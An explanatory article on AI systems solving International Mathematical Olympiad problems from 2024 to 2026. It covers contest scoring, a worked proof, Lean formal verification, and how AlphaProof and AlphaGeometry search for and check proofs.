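# AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

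## The contest, its scoring and the two ways of writing a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students, first held in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. In July 2026, 117 countries sent teams to Shanghai, a record according to the MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Contestants have to write a proof for each of six problems, an argument that derives the claim step by step from facts mathematicians already accept. AI laboratories have announced results on the new problems every summer since 2024, and the best total rose from 28 of 42 points in 2024 to 42 in 2026. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) point to two initiatives behind the contest's standing as a test for AI: the IMO Grand Challenge, which calls for a system that can win gold with computer-checked proofs, and the AIMO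 Prize, which offers money for openly shared models.

The contest takes two mornings. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each session lasts four and a half hours and has three problems, and contestants may bring only writing and drawing instruments, not books, calculators or computers. Each country sends up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university. The countries also propose the problems, which should be new and must not have appeared in any other competition. A jury of team leaders picks six from a confidential shortlist. The novelty matters for AI entries because the training data of a model whose training ended before the contest cannot contain the solutions.

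Each day starts with an easier problem, so the planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, is roughly 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. In 2026 all eighteen members of the Chinese, American and British teams got full marks on Problems 1 and 4, as the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows. On Problem 3 the three teams scored 35, 27 and 8 points respectively, each out of 42.

### Points, medals and cutoffs

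Each solution receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The jury approves a marking scheme for every problem before the contest. Afterwards, each team's leader and deputy leader assess their students' papers, and coordinators, who are markers provided by the host, assess the same papers independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot, the dispute goes to the head marker for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury. Official grading means marking by these coordinators under these schemes.

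A solution earns all seven points only if its argument is complete and correct, but useful partial progress also earns points, and a single point can decide a medal. One British contestant in 2026 scored 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 1, for a total of 29 and a gold medal. Without the point on Problem 6, the medal would have been silver.

The jury sets the medal boundaries after the marking. At most half of the contestants may receive a medal unless two thirds of the jury vote for more, and gold, silver and bronze medals must be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to roughly one contestant in twelve, and the gold cutoff, the lowest total that earns gold, depends on the students' scores. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that since 2015 the jury has chosen between possible numbers of medals without information on the scores behind them, which makes self-interested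 voting harder. In each of the last three years, the jury has given medals to more than half of the contestants, most recently to 349 of 666.

| Year | Contestants | Gold cutoff (of 42) | Gold medals | Perfect human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 58 | 1 |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 72 | 5 |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | 55 | 7 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the IMO's *Results*, except for the perfect scores, which come from Peng's report in the South China Morning Post for 2024 and from Dawn (2025) for 2025. For 2026, the cutoff comes from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), the medal count from Myers's analysis, and the seven perfect scores from *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, for which AFP took the figure from the official scoreboard.

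A gold cutoff of 35 points equals five complete solutions, and a cutoff of 29 equals four plus one point. The lowest cutoff of the past decade was 24, in 2021, while in 1987 gold required a perfect 42. "Gold-medal level" therefore describes a rank among that year's students, and the score needed to reach it changes from year to year.

### What a complete proof contains

Problem 1 of 2026 is short enough to work through in full. A blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers greater than 1, not necessarily different. A move takes two of the numbers, m and n, both greater than 1, and replaces them with

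gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm the least common multiple. Moves continue as long as any are possible. The IMO (2026) asked for proofs of two claims: (a) whatever the choices, after finitely many moves exactly one number M greater than 1 remains, and (b) M does not depend on the choices.

For example, if the board starts with 12 and 18, their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the first move replaces them with 6 and 36/6 = 6. The second move replaces the two 6s with their gcd, 6, and 6/6 = 1. No further move is possible, and M = 6.

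M is not always the gcd of the starting numbers, although it is for 12 and 18, where both are 6. From 4 and 8, the board goes to 4 and 2, then to 2 and 2, then to 2 and 1, so M = 2, while the gcd of 4 and 8 is 4. Most people would begin by trying examples, but examples alone would not earn full marks, no matter how many they tried.

Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, proves both parts in under a page. For part (a), look at what a move does to the board as a whole:

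- If gcd(m, n) = 1, the move leaves 1 and mn. The board gains a 1, and the product of all its numbers stays the same.
- If gcd(m, n) = g > 1, the two new numbers multiply to mn/g, so the product of all the numbers on the board falls.

No move ever touches a 1, so the number of 1s never decreases, and it can increase at most 2026 times. The product never increases, and because it is a positive integer, it can decrease only finitely many times. The moves must therefore end, which happens only when at most one number exceeds 1. A careful contestant adds that at least one number always exceeds 1, because each move leaves either a gcd greater than 1 or the product mn. Chen's notes are deliberately terse and omit this step.

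For part (b), pick a prime p and follow only its exponents, meaning how many times p divides each number. Suppose p has exponent x in m and y in n, with x ≤ y. Then p has exponent x in the gcd and y in the lcm, and so y − x in the quotient. The move turns the pair (x, y) into (x, y − x), and

gcd(x, y − x) = gcd(x, y).

Euclid's algorithm repeats this step to find a greatest common divisor, so the gcd of all the exponents of p on the board never changes. At the end, every number except M is 1, which has exponent 0, so this gcd is the exponent of p in M. The starting numbers therefore determine the exponent of every prime in M, and so determine M.

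In the example with 12 and 18, 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3². The exponents of 2 go from (2, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0), and those of 3 go from (1, 2) to (1, 1) to (1, 0), so M = 2 × 3 = 6. In the example with 4 and 8, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 3, whose gcd is 1, so M = 2.

Problems 1, 2 and 6 of the 2026 paper require only a proof. The other three also require an answer, but that is the smaller part of the work. In Problem 3, two players each mark up to n points on a stick of length 1, cut it at all the marks, and take turns claiming pieces. The most the first player can guarantee is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which someone might well guess from working out the smallest cases. A proof has to show that the first player can always get that much and that the second can always stop the first from getting more.

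Chen describes a common attempt at the second half, in which the second player repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and cuts the longer one, either in half or so that one part matches the other piece. Chen gives a stick in five pieces on which every version of this strategy fails. A solution along these lines would have the right formula and a plausible argument, but it would not be a proof. It would pass a test that only compares final answers with a key. The IMO's graders would not give it full marks, and the formula alone would earn little.

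### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

The argument above for Problem 1 is a natural-language proof, meaning one written in ordinary mathematical prose. It skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, and the reader has to judge whether each gap is harmless. AI models also misjudge gaps when they grade proofs. When NVIDIA entered a system at the 2026 contest, its work scored about 32 points in two separate model-based checks and 30 from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues found that the whole difference came from the models giving too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6.

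A formal proof is written in a computer language strict enough for a program to check every step. Most formal IMO proofs by AI are in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A user states a theorem and builds the proof, usually with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n". Each tactic produces a piece of fully explicit proof. A small core program, the kernel, does nothing except check that explicit proof, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted.

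In Lean, the Euclidean step from Problem 1 could look like this:

```lean
theorem exponent_step (x y : ℕ) (h : x ≤ y) :
    Nat.gcd x (y - x) = Nat.gcd x y := by
  sorry
```

The first line declares two natural numbers and the assumption, labelled h, that x ≤ y. The second line is the claim. The word `sorry` marks the gap where the proof should go. A formal IMO problem has the same form. The prover replaces each `sorry` and leaves the rest of the file unchanged, as a newcomer to the IMO Grand Challenge summarised it in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users. Problems that ask for an answer have two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof.

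The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that when Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has checked that the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in use. A further command lists those axioms, and any hole in the proof, or in a result it relies on, appears in the list as an extra axiom. The manual also warns that Lean code can tamper with how Lean interprets a file, so it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category. For high-stakes cases it recommends a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

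Even the strictest of these checks does not establish that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The assumption h in the example shows how easily the two can differ. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Without h the theorem is false, because for x = 3 and y = 2 the left side is gcd(3, 0) = 3 and the right side is gcd(3, 2) = 1. Over the integers, the same identity holds for all x and y. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, lists this kind of subtraction among the typical sources of error, along with missing brackets and wrong quantifiers. Division by zero can also cause errors, because Lean gives it the value 0.

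A false formal statement tends to get noticed, because nobody can prove it. A statement that is true but too easy is worse. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which means that at some point x, the function's value is at least as high as at every other point y. Reversing the order of "some x" and "every y" gives a different claim, that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y. Lean would accept a proof of it, but that proof would not establish the original theorem.

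An answer can similarly be correct but only restate the question. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, gives a mock olympiad problem that is really Fermat's Last Theorem: find all n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The proper answer is {1, 2}. A program could instead answer "the set of all n for which a solution exists", and Lean would confirm that this equals the set in the question, so a human reviewer would have to reject it.

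Somebody therefore has to compare the formal version with the original. Myers, who chaired the committee that prepared the 2024 shortlist, thinks the risk of mistakes is high when nobody has tested a formal statement by writing a formal solution. Automatic translation from prose, or autoformalisation, does not remove the problem. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to check single steps of prose proofs, warns that a translation may drop an assumption, reverse an implication or substitute a different claim that happens to be provable. A system that works in prose needs no translation and can read the same exam paper as the students, but it has no kernel to check its work.

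### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

The choice between prose and Lean also affects how developers train a system. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Lean can score a formal proof automatically, but another model usually scores a prose proof. NVIDIA's team trained one of its proof writers only on the 9,597 problems that the starting model solved in one, two or three out of four attempts.

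Test-time compute is the computing power that a system uses while solving a problem, as opposed to during training. More of it allows longer reasoning, more attempts and more checking. NVIDIA's 2026 system began each problem with 384 separate attempts at a proof, and its run on the six problems took about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to one AI chip working for 4,800 hours.

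## AlphaProof at IMO 2024: searching for proofs in Lean

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its AI systems had together scored 28 of 42 points on that month's IMO problems, one point below the gold cutoff. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, solved Problem 4. Neither solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, both of which are in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

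| Problem | Area | Task | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find all real numbers with a certain divisibility property | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | Find all pairs (a, b) for which gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a) is eventually constant | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Prove a regularity in a sequence that counts its own repetitions | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | Prove that two angles add up to 180° | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find the fewest attempts that guarantee a way across a grid with hidden monsters | 0 |
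| 6 | Algebra | Find how many values f(r) + f(−r) can take for a certain kind of function | 7 |

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems started work. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while students get four and a half hours for three problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, the chair of the shortlist committee, marked the solutions unofficially under the IMO's scoring rules.

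The first objection was about the time limit. Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team announced the result to Lean users in a discussion thread, *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024). Three minutes later Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, asked whether one can claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem. He added that the students would also have solved far more with three days each. Wieser replied that a medallist probably also has to be human and under 20.

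The marks were less open to dispute. Once the markers agree that a formal statement matches the problem, a finished Lean proof earns seven points, and an unfinished one usually earns nothing. *alphaproof and the imo*, an essay on the Lemmata blog, reports one attempt at partial credit, on Problem 3. Thomas Hubert, who helped lead the work on AlphaProof, said the team thought the system might be close to proving an intermediate result worth one point. They let it run for an extra day, but it got no further.

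### Problem 1 and the missing answer

Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so ⌊1.5⌋ = 1 and ⌊−0.5⌋ = −1.

The number α = 2 works because no rounding is necessary and the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), a multiple of n. Any other even integer 2m also works, since the sum is then m·n(n + 1). But α = 1 fails at n = 2, where the sum is 1 + 2 = 3.

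The proof that only even integers work begins by subtracting an even integer 2m from α, which lowers the sum by m·n(n + 1). This doesn't affect whether n divides the sum, so it is enough to consider values of α greater than −1 and at most 1. Of these, 0 works and 1 fails.

- If α is between 0 and 1, take the first n for which nα is at least 1. All the earlier terms round down to 0 and the last one to 1. The sum is 1, which is not a multiple of n because n is at least 2. With α = 0.4, for example, the terms are 0, 0 and 1, and 3 does not divide 1.
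- If α is between −1 and 0, take the first n for which nα is below −1. The earlier terms all round down to −1 and the last one to −2. The sum is −(n + 1), which again is not a multiple of n.

So the answer is the set of even integers. A student finds it by trying a few values, but Lean can only check a definite claim, and "find all α" isn't one. The team therefore gave AlphaProof a statement with a blank in it, roughly like this:

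```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := by
  sorry
```

The left side of the equation is the set of all real α for which every positive n divides the sum. The underscore on the right marks where the answer goes. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in the Lean community, guessed this form. Wieser confirmed it and said the team had used some tricks to stop AlphaProof from filling the blank with something of the wrong type.

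A language model, the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied the guesses. According to a passage of the AlphaProof paper that a reader quotes in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), the team asked it for hundreds of candidate answers, let it run Python code, and showed it some handwritten examples. The candidates included the right answer for all four problems that needed one (1, 2, 5 and 6).

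Each candidate answer turns the question into a definite statement, which may be false. For Problem 1, "all integers" is a natural wrong guess, and α = 1 with n = 2 refutes it. Gowers explained at the time that the system eliminated many candidates with easy counterexamples like this, then concentrated on the few that were left.

It matters that the system found the answers itself. When another Lean user asked whether people had supplied them, Buzzard said they had not, and that he would otherwise have been "ripping the claim to shreds". Finding the answer is perhaps the easier part of Problem 1, but many people guess wrong on Problem 5.

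### A proof as a game

AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. The position is the Lean proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the facts available for each. A move is a tactic. Lean enforces the rules by either rejecting the tactic or returning the new state. The player wins when no goals remain. This let DeepMind apply AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm it had used to master chess, shogi and Go.

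Suppose that the blank in Problem 1 now contains the even integers. One available move splits the equation between two sets into two goals: every α with the property is an even integer, and every even integer has the property. After a few more moves, the state for the second goal could look like this:

```lean
m : ℤ
n : ℕ
h : 0 < n
⊢ (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * (2 * m)⌋
```

Everything above the last line is given. The last line is the goal, which generalizes the calculation from α = 2.

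A neural network called the proof network reads such a state, suggests tactics to try next, and estimates how promising the state is. This estimate is called the value. The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The parameter count comes from *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the 2025 Nature paper on AlphaProof by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues.

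The network alone would often choose badly, so AlphaProof uses it to guide a tree search. The root of the tree is the original theorem, and each branch is a tactic that leads to a new state. The search repeatedly walks down from the root, tries something new at the end of the path, and updates its estimates on the way back. In AlphaZero's standard rule, which AlphaProof adapts, each step of the walk takes the tactic a with the highest score

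Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value so far after playing a, and P(a) is the probability the network gave to a. N is the number of visits to the state, and N(a) is the number of those visits that tried a. The constant c sets how much to explore. The search tries tactics with high P(a) early, but a tactic's second term shrinks each time it is tried, so the search moves on to other tactics unless the results are good.

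A Lean tactic can contain any expression, so the list of possible moves is effectively infinite, unlike in chess, where the rules determine the list of legal moves. AlphaProof samples six tactics from the network at a state, and samples more if the search keeps returning to that state.

Proof search also differs from chess in that a goal can split into several. Only one of the available tactics has to work, but when a tactic leaves two subgoals, as in Problem 1, the proof needs both. AlphaProof has a special kind of node for this. It scores the split by its hardest subgoal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, a co-author of the Nature paper. In Problem 1, the goal about even integers is a short calculation, while the other needs the whole argument about values between −1 and 1, so averaging their scores would make the proof look easier than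 it is.

A single move can also do a lot of work. Problem 2 of 2020 gives four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 with sum 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in full, has two tactics. The first uses the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². This removes the variable exponents and leaves a polynomial inequality. The second tactic is `nlinarith`, a standard Lean tool that tries to derive an inequality from known ones and their products. AlphaProof gave a few hints, such as the cube of a − b, to `nlinarith`, which then completed the proof. A human solver might well choose the same first step, but would then have to do the algebra.

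### Eighty million problems from one million

The proof network first trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) of mathematics and code. It then trained on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics. Each example paired a proof state with the tactic that a person had used there. The network could learn typical Lean tactics from these examples, but there were far too few to learn how to solve olympiad problems, and people have written very little other Lean to train on.

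Problems written in prose are much easier to find than problems written in Lean, so DeepMind collected about a million prose problems and fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate them. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that each of the translator's training examples consisted of a problem in prose, a written chain of reasoning about how to formalise it, and the formal statement. The model produced several different translations of each problem, for a total of about 80 million formal statements without solutions.

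Many of the translations were wrong. A summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* by the DAIR.AI Academy puts the translator's success rate at 60% on a single attempt. Mistranslated problems were still usable for training, because Lean could check proofs of them. If a translation was false, AlphaProof could try to disprove it, and in the main training run it aimed for a disproof in half of its attempts. At the contest, however, a proof of the wrong statement would earn no points, so DeepMind had people translate the six problems instead of the model that had translated millions of statements for training.

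The reinforcement learning loop then starts with a program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker, which picks a statement and decides how much search to allot to it. AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof. If it finds one, the states and tactics along the way become training data, and AlphaProof uses the improved network on the next statements.

In the matchmaker's selection, a statement classed as "interesting", presumably one that AlphaProof could solve only some of the time, had a weight of 1. An undecided statement had a weight of 0.1, a fully proved one 0.001, and a disproved one 0. A statement's first attempt got a budget of 250 simulations, meaning walks down the search tree. Each failure raised the budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which takes about 27 failures. The system therefore spent little time at first on problems it had no chance of solving, and could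 return to them later with a larger budget.

DeepMind ran this training in the weeks before the contest. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, said in a July 2024 discussion that the ingredients were mostly familiar: automatically formalised problems, search and reinforcement learning. He credited massive compute and a large team that could get the technical details right. After watching a talk by DeepMind's David Silver that October, Rute thought the newer ideas all involved language models, which translated the training problems, guessed the answers and wrote variants of the contest problems.

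### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof could make use of three days because it trained on those variants. With a fixed network, a longer search mostly tries more moves of the same kinds. If the network assigns almost no probability to the key step of a hard problem, the search is unlikely to find that step with a reasonable amount of compute.

AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which the network keeps learning during the contest. A language model writes thousands of variants of the problem AlphaProof is trying to solve. The system then runs the same loop as before. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the training data now consists only of the problem and its variants, instead of the 80 million general statements. Some variants are easier than the original, so AlphaProof can prove them. Each proof makes the network more likely to choose steps that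 work on this kind of problem, and it may eventually be able to prove the original.

For Problem 1, a helpful variant might restrict α to values between 0 and 1. Proving it requires considering the first n for which nα reaches 1. A network that has just learned this trick is more likely to try something similar for negative α, where a slightly different version works. People do much the same when they are stuck, as the Lemmata essay points out, but AlphaProof does it separately for each problem and at a scale no student could match.

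The budget for each statement also grows faster than in the main training run. It starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure.

Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved past IMO problems at different levels of compute, measured in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one TPU, a Google AI chip, running for a day. The problems come from Google's formal-imo benchmark, a collection of IMO problem statements in Lean.

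| Compute per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | With test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | With test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The gain from the second row to the third can't be attributed to test-time training alone, because compute also rose a hundredfold, from twelve TPU-hours to fifty TPU-days. The algebra column gives some reason to think that the method itself helps, since 360 times as much compute added 8 points with search alone, while a further factor of 100 added 15 points with test-time training. In number theory, the longer search added more than the test-time step, 23 points compared with 9.

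The paper also reports results on problems from the Putnam competition for university students in North America. With 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved 67% of the problems in number theory, 64% in analysis and 62% in algebra, but only 39% in linear algebra and 35% in geometry. Geometry was the only subject where more compute didn't reliably help. Search alone had solved 39.5% of the geometry problems at twelve TPU-hours.

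In the IMO table, AlphaProof's results are much weaker in combinatorics than in the other subjects. Increasing the compute time per problem from two minutes to 500 days, a factor of 360,000, raised its success rate in combinatorics only from about one problem in nine to one in five. Its failure to solve two combinatorics problems in 2024 was therefore roughly in line with these results.

### Problem 6 and the proof that AlphaProof found

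Only five contestants solved Problem 6. It is about functions f that take rational numbers to rational numbers. The problem calls such a function aquaesulian, after the Roman name for Bath, the host city, if for every x and y at least one of these two equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to show that there is a number c such that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r varies, for every aquaesulian function f, and to find the smallest such c, which is 2.

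The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x shows that 1 is not enough. The first equation holds whenever the fractional part of x is at least as large as that of y, and the second holds whenever it is at most as large, so at least one always holds. If r is a whole number, f(r) + f(−r) = 0. Otherwise the sum is −2, as with r = ½, where f(½) = −½ and f(−½) = −1½.

It is much harder to show that there are never three values. People usually start by collecting general facts about f:

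- Setting y = x makes the two equations identical, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x) for every x.
- From this it follows that f never takes the same value twice. If f(a) = f(b), then applying the condition to a and b gives a = b in either case.
- Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), and since f never repeats a value, f(0) = 0.
- Setting y = −f(x) then gives f(−f(x)) = −x, again whichever of the two equations holds.

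The last fact connects f(−r) to the inverse of f. The rest of the proof, which is longer and less routine, builds on it.

By contrast, AlphaProof's proof does not appear to establish any general facts about f, according to *alphaproof and the imo*. It applies the condition repeatedly, splits into cases according to which of the two equations holds, and eventually resolves every case, but does little to explain why the answer is 2. The essay calls this approach "a complete grind" and takes it as a sign that the system was not yet doing interesting mathematics.

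That is a fair criticism of the proof as an explanation, but it doesn't affect the score. Lean accepts an ugly proof as readily as an elegant one, and the IMO gives no points for style. The problem is also hard for a person working by hand under a time limit precisely because an "or" doubles the number of cases at each step. A program that never loses track of the cases has an advantage there, and using it seems reasonable.

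The proof of Problem 2 has stranger syntax but more conventional mathematics. Van Doorn noticed that it starts by induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, before introducing any variables. It then does the whole proof in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. The main argument closely matches one of the official solutions, including its key idea of looking at divisibility by ab + 1. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, saw the odd syntax as a sign that AlphaProof was closer to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than to a language model imitating human proofs. Myers suggested that the pointless moves might have given the network more room to compute, since language models sometimes do better when they can write filler before a difficult step, but nobody in the discussion could test this.

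### Why the combinatorics problems resisted

Problem 5 is about a snail named Turbo on a grid with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo starts anywhere in the top row and moves between neighbouring cells. When he meets a monster, the attempt ends and he starts again from the top row, remembering where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can reach the bottom row.

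The answer is three. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. If the monster is not at the edge, the column below it is safe, because a column holds at most one monster. Turbo can enter that column underneath the monster from the left or the right, in each case through one cell of the third row. Those two cells can't both hold monsters, so one of the two routes works. If the monster is at the edge, Turbo needs a zigzag path, but three attempts are still enough. Two attempts are not enough, because he may meet a monster in the first cell he enters in the second row, and on the next attempt in the first cell he enters in the third.

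About a third of the contestants got full marks on this problem. AlphaProof made no progress on it, although it had solved another problem that only five contestants solved.

Part of the reason is that the problem is hard even to state in Lean. Stating it took DeepMind's people more than a day, according to the Lemmata essay. A formal version has to define an attempt, what Turbo knows after each attempt, a strategy as a rule that turns this knowledge into the next attempt, and what it means for a strategy to guarantee success. Gowers also said that strategies are awkward to formalise, even though people find them natural to think about.

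The proofs are long as well. In November 2024, Myers finished a formal solution of Problem 5 that was longer than any other IMO solution in the two main Lean collections. His solution of Problem 3, a few weeks later, was longer still. For both, he used ordinary human arguments as a guide, which AlphaProof did not have.

One Lean user asked why a computer couldn't simulate such games and look for a pattern. Wieser answered that simulation can suggest a strategy, but is a proof only if it covers every possible play by the opponent. With 2022 monsters to place, that is infeasible, so the proof requires an idea about the grid. The blog essay suggests that problems that first require inventing a way to organise the information may be especially hard to learn from a reward given only for a complete proof.

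Google DeepMind also tested an experimental system based on Gemini on the same six problems. This system worked in natural language, so the problems did not need to be translated into Lean. The company described it in one paragraph at the end of its announcement, gave no score, and said only that the results "showed great promise".

### What mathematicians made of it

Gowers, who had marked the solutions, called it very impressive that the program could come up with a non-obvious construction, and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". One of his reservations was that people had translated the problems, though he thought the program had done the essential mathematics. Even so, he told the New York Times that if DeepMind could solve some hard IMO problems, "a useful research tool can't be all that far away".

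Buzzard congratulated the team but was much less optimistic about research. He argued that IMO problems can all be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques, without calculus or group theory, while an advance in research can take months or years. He also pointed out that Lean could not yet express the interesting conjectures in his own field. A system that needs a formal statement can't help with a question that nobody can formalise. Buzzard suspected that this partly explained his disagreement with Gowers, who had recently proved a result that was easy to state in Lean.

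Morrison thought that both the skill and the use were closer than Buzzard suggested. Mathematicians working on a large problem often come across a smaller statement that looks true and would help if it were. A system that could sometimes prove such a statement would be valuable to them even if nobody could understand the proof. Another participant, Luigi Massacci, objected that DeepMind's three days of computing might take many years on an ordinary mathematician's laptop. This was a strong objection to AlphaProof as a practical tool in 2024, but a weaker one to the method, since computing gets cheaper.

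Buzzard admitted that he was hard to satisfy. He could say that a machine had already seen the proof of a known result, or the techniques needed for a new contest problem. The mathematician Will Sawin suggested testing machines on a list of problems left by Paul Erdős, of which 573 were then open. These are research problems, mathematicians solve some of them fairly often, and most are elementary enough to state in Lean.

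By 2026 a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved nine open Erdős problems (*Eureka*, 2026). Gowers's prediction of a useful research tool thus came true within two years, at least for questions of this kind. The Erdős problems do not test Buzzard's point about fields whose conjectures Lean cannot yet express.

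## AlphaGeometry 2: geometry by suggestion and deduction

AlphaProof did not attempt Problem 4, the 2024 geometry problem. Lean's library covered little olympiad geometry and had gaps around notions as basic as incircles and congruence. Hubert and colleagues found many geometry questions impractical even to state in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore gave the problem to AlphaGeometry 2, which solved it within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version.

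Most olympiad geometry fits into a small special language, because the problems keep using the same few kinds of facts about points. The first AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, presented six months before the contest, had nine. They include "these four points lie on a circle" and "these two segments are equally long". A problem in this language is a list of givens followed by a goal. For the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the goal looks like this:

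```
eqangle b a b c c b c a
```

It means that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

### Deduce everything, then add a point

AlphaGeometry has two parts, a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine starts from the given facts and applies fixed rules until it finds nothing new. Some of the rules are geometric, such as the tests for similar triangles. The engine also treats equalities between angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them together. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it derives b = d, because 2b and 2d both equal a + c. The engine takes logarithms to make ratio equations linear, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

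These deductions only relate points already in the diagram. In Trinh and colleagues' illustration, the engine fails to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The language model then adds a new point D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine runs again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

D is an auxiliary point, one that the problem never mentions but the proof uses. There are infinitely many possible auxiliary points, and people have looked for good ways to choose them by computer since 1959. A useless suggestion wastes time, but it can't make the proof wrong, because the engine still has to derive every step. The system can therefore make many guesses. The first AlphaGeometry worked on up to 512 partial constructions at once, for up to 16 rounds.

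The language model needed examples of good auxiliary points to learn from, but hardly any existed in machine-readable form, so the team generated them. A program draws a random diagram, has the engine derive everything it can, and traces each derived fact back to the givens used in its proof. Sometimes the proof uses points that aren't needed to state the fact. Suppose the diagram contains a triangle ABC, the point H where its altitudes meet, and the feet D and E of two altitudes. The engine uses D and E to prove that HA is perpendicular to BC, but stating this fact requires neither point. The program therefore labels D and E as auxiliary points, and the model learns to propose them.

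Three days of computation on 100,000 processors produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which had auxiliary points. The model trained on all 100 million, then again on the 9 million with auxiliary points. It had 151 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as AlphaProof's network. The full system solved 25 of 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards, while the best earlier program, which turns geometry into polynomial equations, solved 10.

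### What the second version changed

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested both versions of AlphaGeometry on every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. There are 45, which become 50 when translated into AlphaGeometry's language because some have two parts. The first version's language could express 66% of the problems, and the system solved 54%. The second version's language could express 88%, and the system solved 84%, or 42 of the 50.

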